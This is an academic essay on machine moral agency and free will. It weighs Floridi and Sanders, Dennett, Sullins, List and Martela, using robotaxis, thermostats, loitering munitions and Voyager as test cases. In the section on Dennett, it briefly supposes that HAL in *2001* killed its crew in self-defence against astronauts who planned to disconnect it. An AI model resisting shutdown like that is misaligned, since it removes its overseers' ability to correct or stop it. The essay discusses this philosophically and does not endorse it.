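A thermostat switches the heating only when the temperature crosses a threshold, so it never changes state without a stimulus and is not autonomous. But this result depends on what the observer records. If the observer records the heating but not the temperature, the heating seems to come on by itself. It is also unclear whether a thermostat is adaptive. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, the theory counts a thermostat as adaptive but not autonomous. Floridi and Sanders describe a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients as neither. The thermostat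 is not an agent on either account, but it is a little worrying that such a simple device is hard to classify.

A robotaxi with fixed software comes closer to being an agent. Suppose it waits behind a parked van for ten seconds and then pulls out, although nothing around it has moved. To a pedestrian, the car has changed state without a stimulus, so it counts as autonomous. But it treats the thousandth van the same way as the first, so it is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. If the pedestrian could see the software's internal timer, the car might not count as autonomous either.

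The retrained fleet is like Menace. A resident who watched Waymo's cars for a year might see them get better at handling parked vans, and would conclude that their rules had changed. An engineer who can inspect the training procedure might say that it had stayed the same while the billions of learned parameters changed, as the beads in Menace's boxes do.

With Waymo's cars, unlike Menace, it is also hard to decide what the adaptive system is. Waymo says its cars learn only through the company's updates, so what adapts is the fleet together with the company's training operation, including the people who run it. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they count organisations as agents. But then the agent is something like Waymo, which is much less surprising than the claim that one of its cars is an agent.

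The update behind Waymo's school bus recall led some of its cars to drive past stopped buses, and anyone watching would have said that the cars' rule had changed. But adaptability requires a system's own interactions to change its rules. An update that engineers release meets this condition only if the engineers are part of the system.

A loitering munition has even less chance to learn, because it destroys itself in its only attack. Its manufacturer could use the recordings to train later munitions, but then the adaptive system would again include the manufacturer. Unless a munition changes its rules in flight, it does not fit the table's description of an agent, so it is not a moral agent either. The theory therefore excludes many of the machines that people worry about most, although critics often treat it as extremely permissive.

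### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. Their definition sets no condition on what the agent knows, wants or intends.

Floridi and Sanders use a thought experiment to argue that a machine without a mind can be a moral agent. A security camera in a hospital shows two agents, H and W. Both respond to a patient's condition, make decisions that affect her surroundings and change their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. According to Floridi and Sanders, observers who cannot tell from the footage which is which should agree that both are moral agents.

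This works only if the camera shows everything that matters morally. A camera may also fail to show whether a nurse gave a fatal dose by mistake or on purpose, yet the difference matters morally. Lucas (2012) similarly argues in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* that no level of abstraction is natural and that this one is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria of being interactive, autonomous and adaptive. If a tentacle is still only part of an agent, then meeting the criteria is not enough to make a machine an agent.

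### One metre from a pedestrian

Floridi and Sanders also define morality as a threshold on the observables. A formula called the threshold function turns the observed values into a single number, and people agree in advance on the highest acceptable value, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if all its actions keep this number at or below the tolerance, and morally evil if any action pushes it higher.

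Suppose a city decides that a robotaxi should stay at least 1 metre away from pedestrians. If *d* is the distance in metres, the threshold function can be 1 − *d*, with a tolerance of 0. The car passes three pedestrians and logs the following distances.

| Distance (*d*) | Threshold function (1 − *d*) | Within the tolerance of 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | −0.4 | Yes |
| 1.1 m | −0.1 | Yes |
| 0.8 m | 0.2 | No |

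On the 2004 wording, the third pass makes the car evil. An evil robotaxi would just be an artificial agent that does something morally bad, and the word does not imply malice. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders start from the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as torture, which human agents produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. They argue that autonomous software produces a hybrid kind that fits neither category well.

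Even in this thin sense, whether the car counts as good depends heavily on the formula. If the city had applied the threshold to the average of the three distances, which is 1.1 metres, the car would be good. The city could instead allow breaches in up to 1% of passes. The car would not be good yet, because it has breached in one pass out of three. But if it keeps its distance in the next 197 passes, the rate falls to 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and the car becomes good, even though it came just as close to the third pedestrian as before.

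Floridi and Sanders face the same choice with an email filter. Calling the filter bad for misplacing a single message seems too strict when the software is still learning, so they suggest allowing a fixed percentage of errors. This is sensible for email, but with pedestrians an acceptable error rate could hide the fact that every error involved a child.

The distance measurement also doesn't distinguish between a car approaching a person and a person approaching a car. A passenger who opens the door of a parked robotaxi is well within 1 metre, so every pick-up would count as a violation. The city could fix this by adding the car's speed to the observables and counting only breaches by a moving car. But then it would have to decide whether to count a breach when someone stumbles towards a car crawling along in a queue. Each fix requires people to make another judgement about how much care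 a car should take around them. Floridi and Sanders agree that human beings set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement.

If a misaligned sensor caused the 0.8-metre pass, the car seems faulty rather than evil, and a mechanic can fix it. If the cause was a planner that gives up some of the pedestrian's space to save time, no part has failed. Something is morally wrong, but it is natural to blame whoever chose the weights. The case for calling the car itself bad is strongest if the trade-off emerged from training and nobody chose it. Even then, the threshold shows only that the car fell short of a standard, as a bridge that sways too much does. Meeting the three criteria would make the car a moral agent, unlike the bridge, but whether it meets them depends on how it is described.

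### Accountable but not responsible

The most influential part of the theory is its distinction between accountability and responsibility. Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source of it. The agent is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states. They concede that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent.

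"Accountable" usually means more than it does for Floridi and Sanders. Himma, for example, ties it to having duties. A robotaxi could be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense without being able to answer for anything. On their view, then, an action can be the machine's own even if the machine can't answer for it.

Floridi and Sanders think accountability is useful because it gives people a reason to act on the machine. They propose three kinds of censure for an immoral artificial agent: monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. Antivirus programs already do something similar when they repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. For a robotaxi, the equivalents would be a software update, suspension from the roads and permanent withdrawal. However, NHTSA can already seek a recall of an unsafe car without regarding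 it as a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders also ask whether a professional code of ethics could apply to machines. They go through 16 ethical guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and find only one, improving public understanding, that might not make sense for an artificial agent. But a guideline such as avoiding harm can make sense as a specification for a car without making sense as the car's duty, just as engineers specify that brakes must not fail without thinking that the brakes have a duty.

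Floridi and Sanders have a practical motive for this view. Teams write large programs, which contain components bought from other companies and interact with other software in ways nobody foresaw. Floridi and Sanders think the traditional search for a guilty individual sometimes continues long after it stops making sense. If people could identify a machine as the source of the harm, they could correct it without inventing a culprit. Companies could misuse this reasoning to end the search early, though Floridi and Sanders hold that those who create artificial agents have special responsibilities for them.

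### Goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders reply to four reasons for thinking that their level of abstraction leaves out something essential.

One might object that machines lack goals. They reply that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, but machines would show it too, so it can't be what separates them from people. They leave it off so that the theory can cover groups and institutions. The reply succeeds if having a goal just means behaving in a goal-directed way, since a robotaxi bound for the airport will go round a closed road and still get there. But it doesn't address the objection that a machine has no goals of its own. The passenger chose the airport, and nothing in the car's behaviour suggests that arriving matters to it.

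A more serious objection is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has reliable access to another agent's mental states, so an analysis should stick to what is observable. In their view, an agent that takes part in the "moral game" is a moral agent, and whether it means to take part matters only later, when people ask about responsibility. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies with no feelings or intentions, because their actions would still increase or reduce welfare.

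This reply shows at most that intentions are hard to observe, not that they are unnecessary. Courts regularly infer intentions from evidence, such as whether a driver braked or accelerated towards the victim. Intentions also help determine what someone did, not just whether they are to blame. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The argument about consequentialism proves little, because earthquakes also reduce welfare, and Floridi and Sanders don't want to count earthquakes as moral agents.

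"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" answers the objection that machines are not free by arguing that artificial agents are non-deterministic and that they pass the usual test for freedom: they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. According to the paper, they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. The appeal to non-determinism is weak. Menace draws its beads at random, which gives it no more control over its moves than a gambler has over a roulette wheel. The test about choosing differently is stronger, and many philosophers apply something like it to people even if determinism is true. But it presupposes that the machine makes choices in the relevant sense. The invented robotaxi in the scoring example would have swerved if its engineers had changed a weight, but calling this "choosing differently" assumes the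 freedom that the objection denies.

The last objection concerns responsibility, and Floridi and Sanders regard it as the only strong one. Critics say it is empty to call a machine a moral agent if it can never deserve praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders reply that identifying the source of a moral action is different from deciding whether that source is responsible. They give three examples. Parents morally evaluate what small children do before the children are responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a good action even though the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus, in the Greek tragedy, tries hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but does both, so he is the source of the evil without being to blame.

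The general point is good and resembles Semler's distinction between acting wrongly and being culpable, but the examples don't show that it applies to machines. Oedipus is a normal adult who understands that killing one's father is wrong, and he is excused in this case because he didn't know who the man was. The child is learning to understand such things. The dog is the closest parallel to a robotaxi, but it is also the least convincing example. If the search really is a game for the dog, many people would say that the rescue was a good thing but not a morally good act by the dog.

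### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept levels of abstraction but use them to argue against Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. They compare the view of the user, who sees only what the machine does, with that of the designer, who can also see its control table, which specifies what the machine will do in each situation. A very simple control table for a robotaxi at a crossing might be: "If the crossing is clear, proceed. If someone is waiting, slow down. If someone is crossing, stop."

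If the machine cannot modify this table, its designer can see that each response was in the table before the journey began. A passenger who notices the car slowing for one person and stopping for another might still think that it is using its judgement. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that, from the designer's view, a fixed table distinguishes an artificial agent from a human one. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

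A modifiable table is one that the machine can change as it operates. For example, the robotaxi might learn to slow down earlier near schools. Grodzinsky and colleagues also consider a machine that has a fully modifiable table and is capable of "learning\*" and "intentionality\*", where the asterisks mark the machine versions of these capacities. They grant that it could meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility for its behaviour.

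Floridi and Sanders could agree that a machine with a fixed control table is not an agent on the designer's description, since it isn't adaptive. The dispute is over whose description should count. A pedestrian who wants to predict whether a car will stop needs only the user's view. Someone who wants to know why the car hit a child, and who could have prevented it, needs the designer's view, which contains information that the user's view leaves out. Floridi and Sanders say that informativeness is one reason to prefer one level of description to another. This seems to favour Grodzinsky and colleagues whenever the question is about wrongdoing. But the same argument may imply that people aren't agents either, if a complete description of a person's brain would make the person look like a machine with a control table. That problem is part of the debate about determinism.

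Their claim about the fully modifiable table is less damaging to the theory, because a designer can be responsible for a machine that is also accountable, just as parents can be partly responsible for what a teenager does. But the claim does undermine the idea that a machine's ability to learn is enough to release its designers from responsibility. Waymo decides what its training rewards and which software to release, so it is still responsible for those decisions when a retrained fleet behaves badly.

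### Has the theory changed the subject?

Many critics suspect that Floridi and Sanders have kept the words "moral agent" but changed what they mean. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) supports at least this description, contrasting Himma, who tries to give a general definition of moral agency, with Floridi and Sanders, who propose to change the current one. Fabio Fossa makes a similar observation in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), pointing out that computer scientists can use the three criteria because they are quantitative and deal only with causes and effects. The criteria define a technical notion of agency, and how it relates to human agency is a further question.

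Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri turn this into an objection by distinguishing behaviour from action. People explain why someone drinks a glass of milk by citing mental states, such as the person's belief that milk will quench their thirst. Many philosophers hold that an event counts as an action only if such states cause it. A program that screens job applicants may have important moral effects, but Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri say it processes information without understanding justice or harm. On this view, the program's behaviour is not action, so the program cannot act wrongly.

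The best reply is that changing a concept can improve it. People once classed whales as fish, and calling them mammals seemed wrong until the reasons became familiar. Floridi and Sanders openly want to revise the concept of a moral agent. They think this would let people discuss harms caused by software, animals and organisations in the same terms, and correct the source of a harm even when nobody deserves punishment. They can also say that tying every moral judgement to blame is a prejudice built into the traditional concept, which already fits companies and children badly.

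This is a reasonable defence of revising concepts in general, but it is less persuasive for this revision. Classing whales as mammals drew attention to facts about them, such as that they breathe air and feed their young on milk. Calling a robotaxi a moral agent adds nothing to our understanding of the car beyond what we could express by saying that its software caused a harm and needs to change. Brey offers a more modest term, "moral factor", for any component of a network that has moral implications. An investigator could use it to describe the car's part in a collision without suggesting that the car could answer for it. Floridi and Sanders might object that this puts a learning fleet in the same category as a speed bump. The two do differ, but the word "adaptive" already marks the difference without encouraging anyone to blame the car.

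Sullins builds on their position and tries to narrow the gap by also requiring apparent intentions and a form of responsibility. This makes his a different theory, with requirements that are harder for a machine to meet.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has continued to defend the idea that machines can be agents without minds. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) applies it to large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which he argues process the form of a text statistically without understanding its meaning. He thinks these models are new in that people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He contrasts them with a wave in the sea, which affects the world but cannot learn to improve its effects. The contrast recalls the criterion of adaptability, and he cites the 2004 paper when he calls the models a new form of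 artificial agency.

Floridi develops the view in his book *La differenza fondamentale* ("The fundamental difference", 2025), published in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence", 2026). According to Montanucci's (2026) review of the Italian edition, Floridi still counts AI systems as agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptive. But he holds that their agency is fundamentally different from human agency, because they lack intentionality, consciousness and the capacity to set their own purposes. In a lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he suggests that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are.

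None of this contradicts the 2004 paper, which never claimed that machines have minds. But Floridi now puts much more emphasis on what machines lack, which critics of mindless morality consider necessary for moral agency. A reader could accept everything he now says about agency without intelligence and still deny that a robotaxi is a moral agent.

Some philosophers reject even the more modest claim. Van Lier denies that the makers of language models have separated agency from intelligence, and defends a narrower use of "agent". Striano says in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition. If solving problems is enough, a robotaxi that brakes for a child within a fraction of a second has some intelligence. If intelligence also requires understanding, the cars that drove past school buses to get out of the buses' way are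 good evidence for Floridi's view that a machine can act successfully most of the time without intelligence.

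## Is it enough that we explain a machine by its intentions?

Floridi and Sanders leave intentions out of their definition of a moral agent. Other philosophers include them but set a fairly low bar, which a machine meets if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has intentions. A passenger who says that a robotaxi "wants to turn left but thinks the cyclist is going straight on" is explaining its behaviour this way. If such explanations are enough, we could establish that the car has intentions without first finding out whether it has experiences.

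### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature, for example to work out how far a car with locked wheels will skid. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as its makers intended, so we expect a car to slow down when someone presses the brake. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act on those beliefs and desires. We do this when we expect a driver who is late for work to speed up at an amber light.

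*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. This excludes trivial cases such as a lectern, since we learn nothing new about a lectern by saying that it believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there. A chess computer does fit the definition. Its human opponent can't work out what the circuits will do next, but can often predict that the computer will take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "sees" that nothing protects the queen.

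### Dennett's test for blame

Even Dennett does not think that being an intentional system is enough to deserve blame. His essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which MIT Press republished online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), is about the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It begins with newspaper reports from 1981 that a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan had pushed a repairman against a machine, which crushed him. Dennett points out that machines kill workers every day, and suggests that this accident made the news abroad only because people imagine that a robot might have a mind.

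Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require the killer to feel anything, since cold-blooded killers are also guilty of murder. Dennett thinks many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs in a "skeletal" form. His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. In that game, Deep Blue took a distant pawn while its own king was under heavy attack, a move its designers would never have dared to make. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue beat Kasparov and its designers didn't, just as Kasparov's teachers didn't win his games.

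But there is little anyone could blame Deep Blue for. It could not cheat, and it could not have known that a human player ought sometimes to lose on purpose, for example to save a life. Dennett argues that to be morally responsible, it would have to become a higher-order intentional system, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. A driver who thinks "I am too sure of myself on this road" has a belief about her beliefs. If she also wishes she cared less about arriving on time, she has a desire about a desire.

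These states matter because they let an agent criticise and change the policies behind its behaviour, which makes it teachable. Deep Blue monitored itself to some extent, since it did not search the same line of play twice. But its designers had built this in, and Deep Blue could not reconsider it.

Dennett treats higher-order states as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. A moral agent also needs to know enough about human life to have some understanding or empathy, though he requires only a little, since we hold many obtuse people responsible. Even an agent that meets these conditions may have an excuse, a question that doesn't arise for a thermostat. HAL, for example, might have been insane, brainwashed so that it no longer responded to reasons, or acting in self-defence against astronauts who planned to disconnect it.

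A robotaxi monitors itself more than Deep Blue did. Waymo's software checks each proposed path before the car follows it, and in Austin one of its cars sent a remote assistant a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. This looks a little like a belief about the car's own uncertainty. But a fixed rule could produce the same query, for example by sending one whenever a classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The car could not then consider whether it relied too much on its assistants, so people at Waymo have to do that.

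Some newer driving models also generate text about what they are doing, and a language model can easily write "I may be wrong about this". This removes one difference between machines and people, since Dennett mentions that Deep Blue could not talk about its own play. However, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of a driving model's text often had little effect on its path. The self-criticism Dennett has in mind must be able to change what the machine does, so a sentence about a belief is not yet enough.

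### Sullins's three questions

Sullins asks less about a robot's inner life than Dennett does, and more about its role among people. He has three questions.

- Is the robot significantly autonomous? It must not be under anyone's direct control, and the better it achieves its tasks, the more agency it has.
- Is its behaviour intentional? The behaviour must be so complex that we are forced to explain it by a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
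- Is it in a position of responsibility? We must be unable to make sense of its behaviour without assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

If the answer to all three is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction, the robot is a moral agent. The intentions and beliefs can be only apparent. Sullins defends this by pointing out that nobody can prove that other people have intentions in the strongest sense either. His example is a robot that looks after the elderly. If it does a nurse's work, and we can understand its behavior only by supposing it "believes" it has a duty to its patients, it is a moral agent, whether or not it is conscious.

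Sullins adds that such a robot would be "quite a machine" and that nobody was selling one when he wrote. He warns against using less capable machines as if they were full moral agents. Yet he says that the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction but not others. These statements are consistent only if moral agency comes in degrees, but his three questions look like a pass-or-fail test.

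A thermostat fails the second question because we don't have to credit it with an intention to do good or harm. A robotaxi does better because it is autonomous, driving itself even when it requests advice, and has a social role that carries duties when a person fills it. But the behavior of the cars that drove past school buses is hard to understand if we assume they "believed" they had a duty to the children. It is much easier to understand once we know that their software instructed them not to hold up priority vehicles.

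The answers for a loitering munition depend on the model. When an operator picks a Harop's target, the Harop is close to a telerobot in the decision that matters most. A Harpy is autonomous after launch, and its attack may look deliberate and calculated, which Sullins counts in favour of intention. But nothing in its behaviour suggests a responsibility to anyone. A soldier who holds fire when a bus drives up to a radar station shows such a responsibility, but a Harpy continues its attack while the radar is transmitting.

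Sullins compares robots to guide dogs to argue against the tool view, and he gives two reasons why the dog itself deserves moral praise. The first is that anything that performs its function well has as much moral value as the actions it makes possible. This applies to a robotaxi that takes a blind passenger to hospital, but it applies equally to a white cane. The second, which he admits is more contentious, is that a dog has wants and a well-being of its own, perhaps enough for some "meagre" moral responsibilities. That would distinguish the dog from the cane, but it would distinguish a robot from the cane only if the robot's wants were also its own. Apparent wants don't seem to be enough, since we praise the dog partly because it really does want things.

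### List's three conditions for free will

List considers free will necessary for moral responsibility. He thinks an AI system could have it if it meets three conditions.

The first is intentional agency, meaning that the system pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. A belief here is just a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how things should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. The second is alternative possibilities, meaning that the system could do more than one thing. The third is causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

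List says judges already rely on these conditions. They hold a competent adult responsible for a planned crime but not a sleepwalker for an accident, and they don't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature.

The condition about alternatives seems to exclude computers. Sullins describes a robot called PERI, which Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory programmed either to hold a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a bad one. Bringsjord uses PERI to argue that no robot can be a moral agent, because a program or a random element determines what it does.

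List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a parked van. We might describe its state as "behind the van, next lane clear, heading for the airport". Many detailed states of its computer fit this description. In some, the next calculation makes the car pull out, and in others it makes the car wait another second. If the software is deterministic, each detailed state allows only one next step. But our description doesn't specify which detailed state the computer is in, so it leaves both actions open.

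More formally, let *S* be the state of the system as we describe it when we treat it as an agent, and let *M*(*S*) be the set of all detailed states that fit *S*. An action is possible for the agent in *S* if at least one state in *M*(*S*) leads to that action. Several actions can therefore be possible in *S* even though each state in *M*(*S*) leads to exactly one.

List locates alternatives at the level of the agent because choices appear only there. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that the voter considered the options and chose one, and could have chosen another. A complete description of the voter's neurons would not mention parties. Similarly, someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction is asking why it kept going rather than stopping. An explanation that treats the car as choosing between the two addresses that contrast.

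One might object that these alternatives only reflect our ignorance of the details. A tossed coin could also land either way if we describe it only as "spinning in the air", and nobody thinks that it chooses. List accepts that any system with several levels of description can be deterministic at one level and not at another. On his view, the robotaxi's open possibilities are options because the best explanation of the car treats it as an agent choosing between them. So the argument about levels shows that deterministic software doesn't rule out free will, but it doesn't show that the car has any. Whether it does depends almost entirely on the first condition.

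Causal control has the same limitation. List says that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. A robotaxi's destination meets both conditions. If the car had not been going to the airport, it would not have taken the airport exit, and with the airport as its destination, it would still have taken that exit in slightly heavier traffic. But a thermostat's setting also meets them. If someone had set it to 15°C instead of 20°C, the heating would not have come on at 18°C, and with the 20°C setting, it would still have come on at 17.9°C. Whether the thermostat controls its action in List's sense therefore depends on whether its setting counts as a desire.

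List doesn't think it is enough to explain a machine by its intentions. He would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so, and we can explain a thermostat perfectly well as a mechanical device. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that assigns a next move to every position on the board. Here he disagrees with Dennett, who credits Deep Blue with beliefs and desires. But List admits in a footnote that the rule may be hard to state without mentioning the computer's objective, in which case the explanation still relies on goals.

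Meeting all three conditions would not be enough to make a machine a moral agent. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but that animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. So his paper better supports the claim that machines could make choices than the claim that anyone could blame them for those choices.

### Voyager and the assassin drone

Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further and argues that some AI agents already have what he calls functional free will. An entity has it if we can't understand and predict what it does without assuming that it has intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over its actions. He distinguishes this from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect, and says that his argument doesn't show that the agents are conscious. List broadly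 agrees with his approach but dislikes the distinction, because it may suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. List says that his own aim is to supply a framework, and he doesn't claim that current systems meet the conditions.

One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, a computer game in which players explore a world, gather materials and build things. According to its developers' summary, quoted by Stephen Downes, Voyager has three parts. An automatic curriculum selects tasks that encourage exploration, a growing library stores skills as computer code, and a prompting procedure uses errors and feedback from the game to improve that code. A large language model writes the code. For example, if the task is to make a stone pickaxe, Voyager may detect that it has no stone, write a program to collect some, fail because it lacks the right tool, and revise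 the program.

Voyager is a good case for the intentional stance. An observer who knows that it is trying to get a pickaxe can predict that it will look for stone, and that it will try something else if the first attempt fails. Predicting this from the billions of numbers inside the language model would be hopeless. But people can read Voyager's task and the code it stores, and its developers decided that the curriculum should favour exploration. They could therefore explain much of its behaviour by describing how its parts work together, without saying that it wants anything. Martela's claim that his explanation is the "only viable" one seems too strong, though it is often the most convenient.

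His other example, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's press release about the study, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, describes Spitenik as having the cognitive function of today's unmanned aircraft, and also as a generative agent powered by a large language model. The Debrief reported that Martela had examined an AI agent "used in autonomous aerial systems", which makes Spitenik sound like a real weapon.

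Spitenik is very different from the munitions described earlier. Martela is writing about agents that create their own goals, turn them into concrete plans and adjust their tactics in response to what they sense. Neither a Harpy nor a drone with terminal guidance does this. Even if software in some newer drone selects the target, choosing the best match from a list of vehicle types is far simpler than devising a plan to kill someone.

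A fictional example can still support a conditional claim. If a drone could pursue a person through a city, abandon plans that failed and invent new ones, we would probably have to explain it by its goals. But the example can't show that any deployed drone works like this, and Martela invented the behaviour that makes the explanation compelling.

Martela's argument also does not establish that Spitenik would be morally responsible for a killing. He told ZME Science that we have to conclude that anything meeting all three conditions has free will. But in comments on the study, he described free will as a key condition for moral responsibility, not a sufficient one, which is also List's position. The press release's full title adds that "we need to give it a moral compass", which suggests that an agent could have functional free will without having a moral compass.

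### When is talk of goals more than shorthand?

Sometimes we mention a machine's goals because we cannot explain its behaviour as well without them. At other times, "it wants to" is just shorthand for a control program that somebody could describe in full. The following table compares the two kinds of explanation for machines discussed so far.

| Machine | Explanation that mentions goals | Explanation that does not | Do we need the goals? |
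|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that it is colder | It turns the heating on below 20°C | No |
| Harpy | It wants to destroy enemy radars | It dives at the source of any signal that matches its list | No |
| Robotaxi, with scores written by engineers | It wants to avoid the pedestrian without braking hard | It takes the path with the lowest score | Only as shorthand |
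| Robotaxi, with a learned driving model | The same | Nobody can state the rule briefly | Perhaps, for some purposes |
| Voyager | It wants a pickaxe and knows that it needs stone | The curriculum sets a task and the language model writes code for it | Often, to predict its next step |

The thermostat and the Harpy are easy cases because we can explain them briefly and completely without mentioning goals. A radar crew under attack might say that the Harpy is hunting them, and could correctly predict that it will attack them if they keep transmitting. But they could make the same prediction knowing only that the Harpy attacks sources of radar signals that match a list. This also better explains why the Harpy would attack a matching radar in a hospital car park.

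List's contrast between goals and low-level algorithms leaves out a third way to explain the robotaxi, which is to take the design stance and say that its planner scores each path, giving a certain weight to the pedestrian's risk of injury. This explanation is brief and general, and it doesn't require us to attribute desires to the car or trace billions of calculations. In the invented example of braking and swerving, we can also use it to predict exactly when the car will change its behaviour, which we can't do if we know only that the car "wants to avoid the pedestrian".

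Waymo's school bus recall is a more interesting test, because the intentional explanation fits the facts quite well. We could say that the cars believed they were in the bus's way and wanted to get out of it. But nobody would have reached this explanation by asking what a sensible driver would believe and want beside a stopped school bus. We first have to know about the feature for priority vehicles, and then describe it in terms of beliefs and desires.

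*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, defends the intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining language models. A commenter replies that any intentional stance comes with many small assumptions, which we learn to adjust until the stance suits the system in question, so applying it to language models gives us much less predictive power than it seems to. If we have to learn separately how a robotaxi's "desires" differ from a driver's in each new situation, calling them "desires" does little to help us predict the car.

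A learned driving model is the hardest case for the view that a machine's "goal" is shorthand for its program, because it has no short program for the word to stand for. List says that we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically infeasible. But complexity alone can't be enough, since the weather is also too complex to predict in detail, and attributing intentions to it doesn't help us predict it. We also need evidence that some goal inside the model makes the difference to what the car does.

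Manalu and colleagues tested something close to List's idea of causal control. In two of their four models, the stated reason did not control the path. Something else inside the model might have controlled it, such as a representation of the pedestrian combined with a learned tendency to keep away from people. If researchers found such a state and could predictably change the driving by changing it, they would have a much better reason to speak of the car's goals.

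Who is doing the explaining also matters. A pedestrian who wonders whether a robotaxi will stop has no access to its software and may have nothing better than the intentional stance. An engineer with the logs has something better. Since List wants the best explanation of a system, he should give more weight to the engineer's. In his 2024 preprint, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to treat a system as a choosing agent, but in later versions he asks only whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. Current robotaxis probably fail the stricter test. They might pass the looser one, because passengers and other road users have good reasons to think of a car as trying to get somewhere.

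### Whose intentions are they?

Even if we can't explain some machine without intentions, one might object that an explanation's usefulness to us does not make the intentions the machine's own. *AI and World Models* (2026) raises a similar worry. It describes the intentional stance as an instinct that evolved for dealing with people and now leads users to credit language models with beliefs and feelings they don't have.

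Dennett and List answer this differently. In a March 2025 draft of his paper, List suggests that Dennett would reject the objection outright, because on Dennett's account a system is an intentional agent if treating it as one is useful enough for explaining its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" has intentions. This fits an idea Dennett discusses in an earlier paper, *Conditions of Personhood*, that whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude others take towards it.

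List thinks many people will find this unsatisfying, since it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and List thinks we can believe in a system's intentions for the same reason. He also denies that a low-level description of a machine rules out a higher-level one, since we can describe people as collections of cells and still describe them as agents.

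List's reply is better, because it allows us to be wrong. A user who feels sure that a chatbot loves her may find that belief useful for predicting its messages, and on List's account it could still be false. If explanatory success is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that researchers should examine a language model's inner workings rather than judge its intelligence purely from the outside. In a well-known argument for caution about outward behaviour, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. It would seem intelligent from the outside, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the list.

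Examining a machine's internals can also support the view that it has beliefs. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably track places and dates, and described these as ingredients of a model of the world. He also cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations could help a system predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. *AI and World Models* is therefore too quick to conclude that language models have no beliefs. But representing where a city or a pedestrian is falls well short of having a goal of one's own.

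Another version of the objection is that a machine's goals come from people. The thermostat's target temperature comes from the householder, the robotaxi's destination from the passenger, and the Harpy's targets from the army. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether such systems are extensions or replacements of human will. If a weapon only extends the will of the people who launch it, its apparent intention is theirs.

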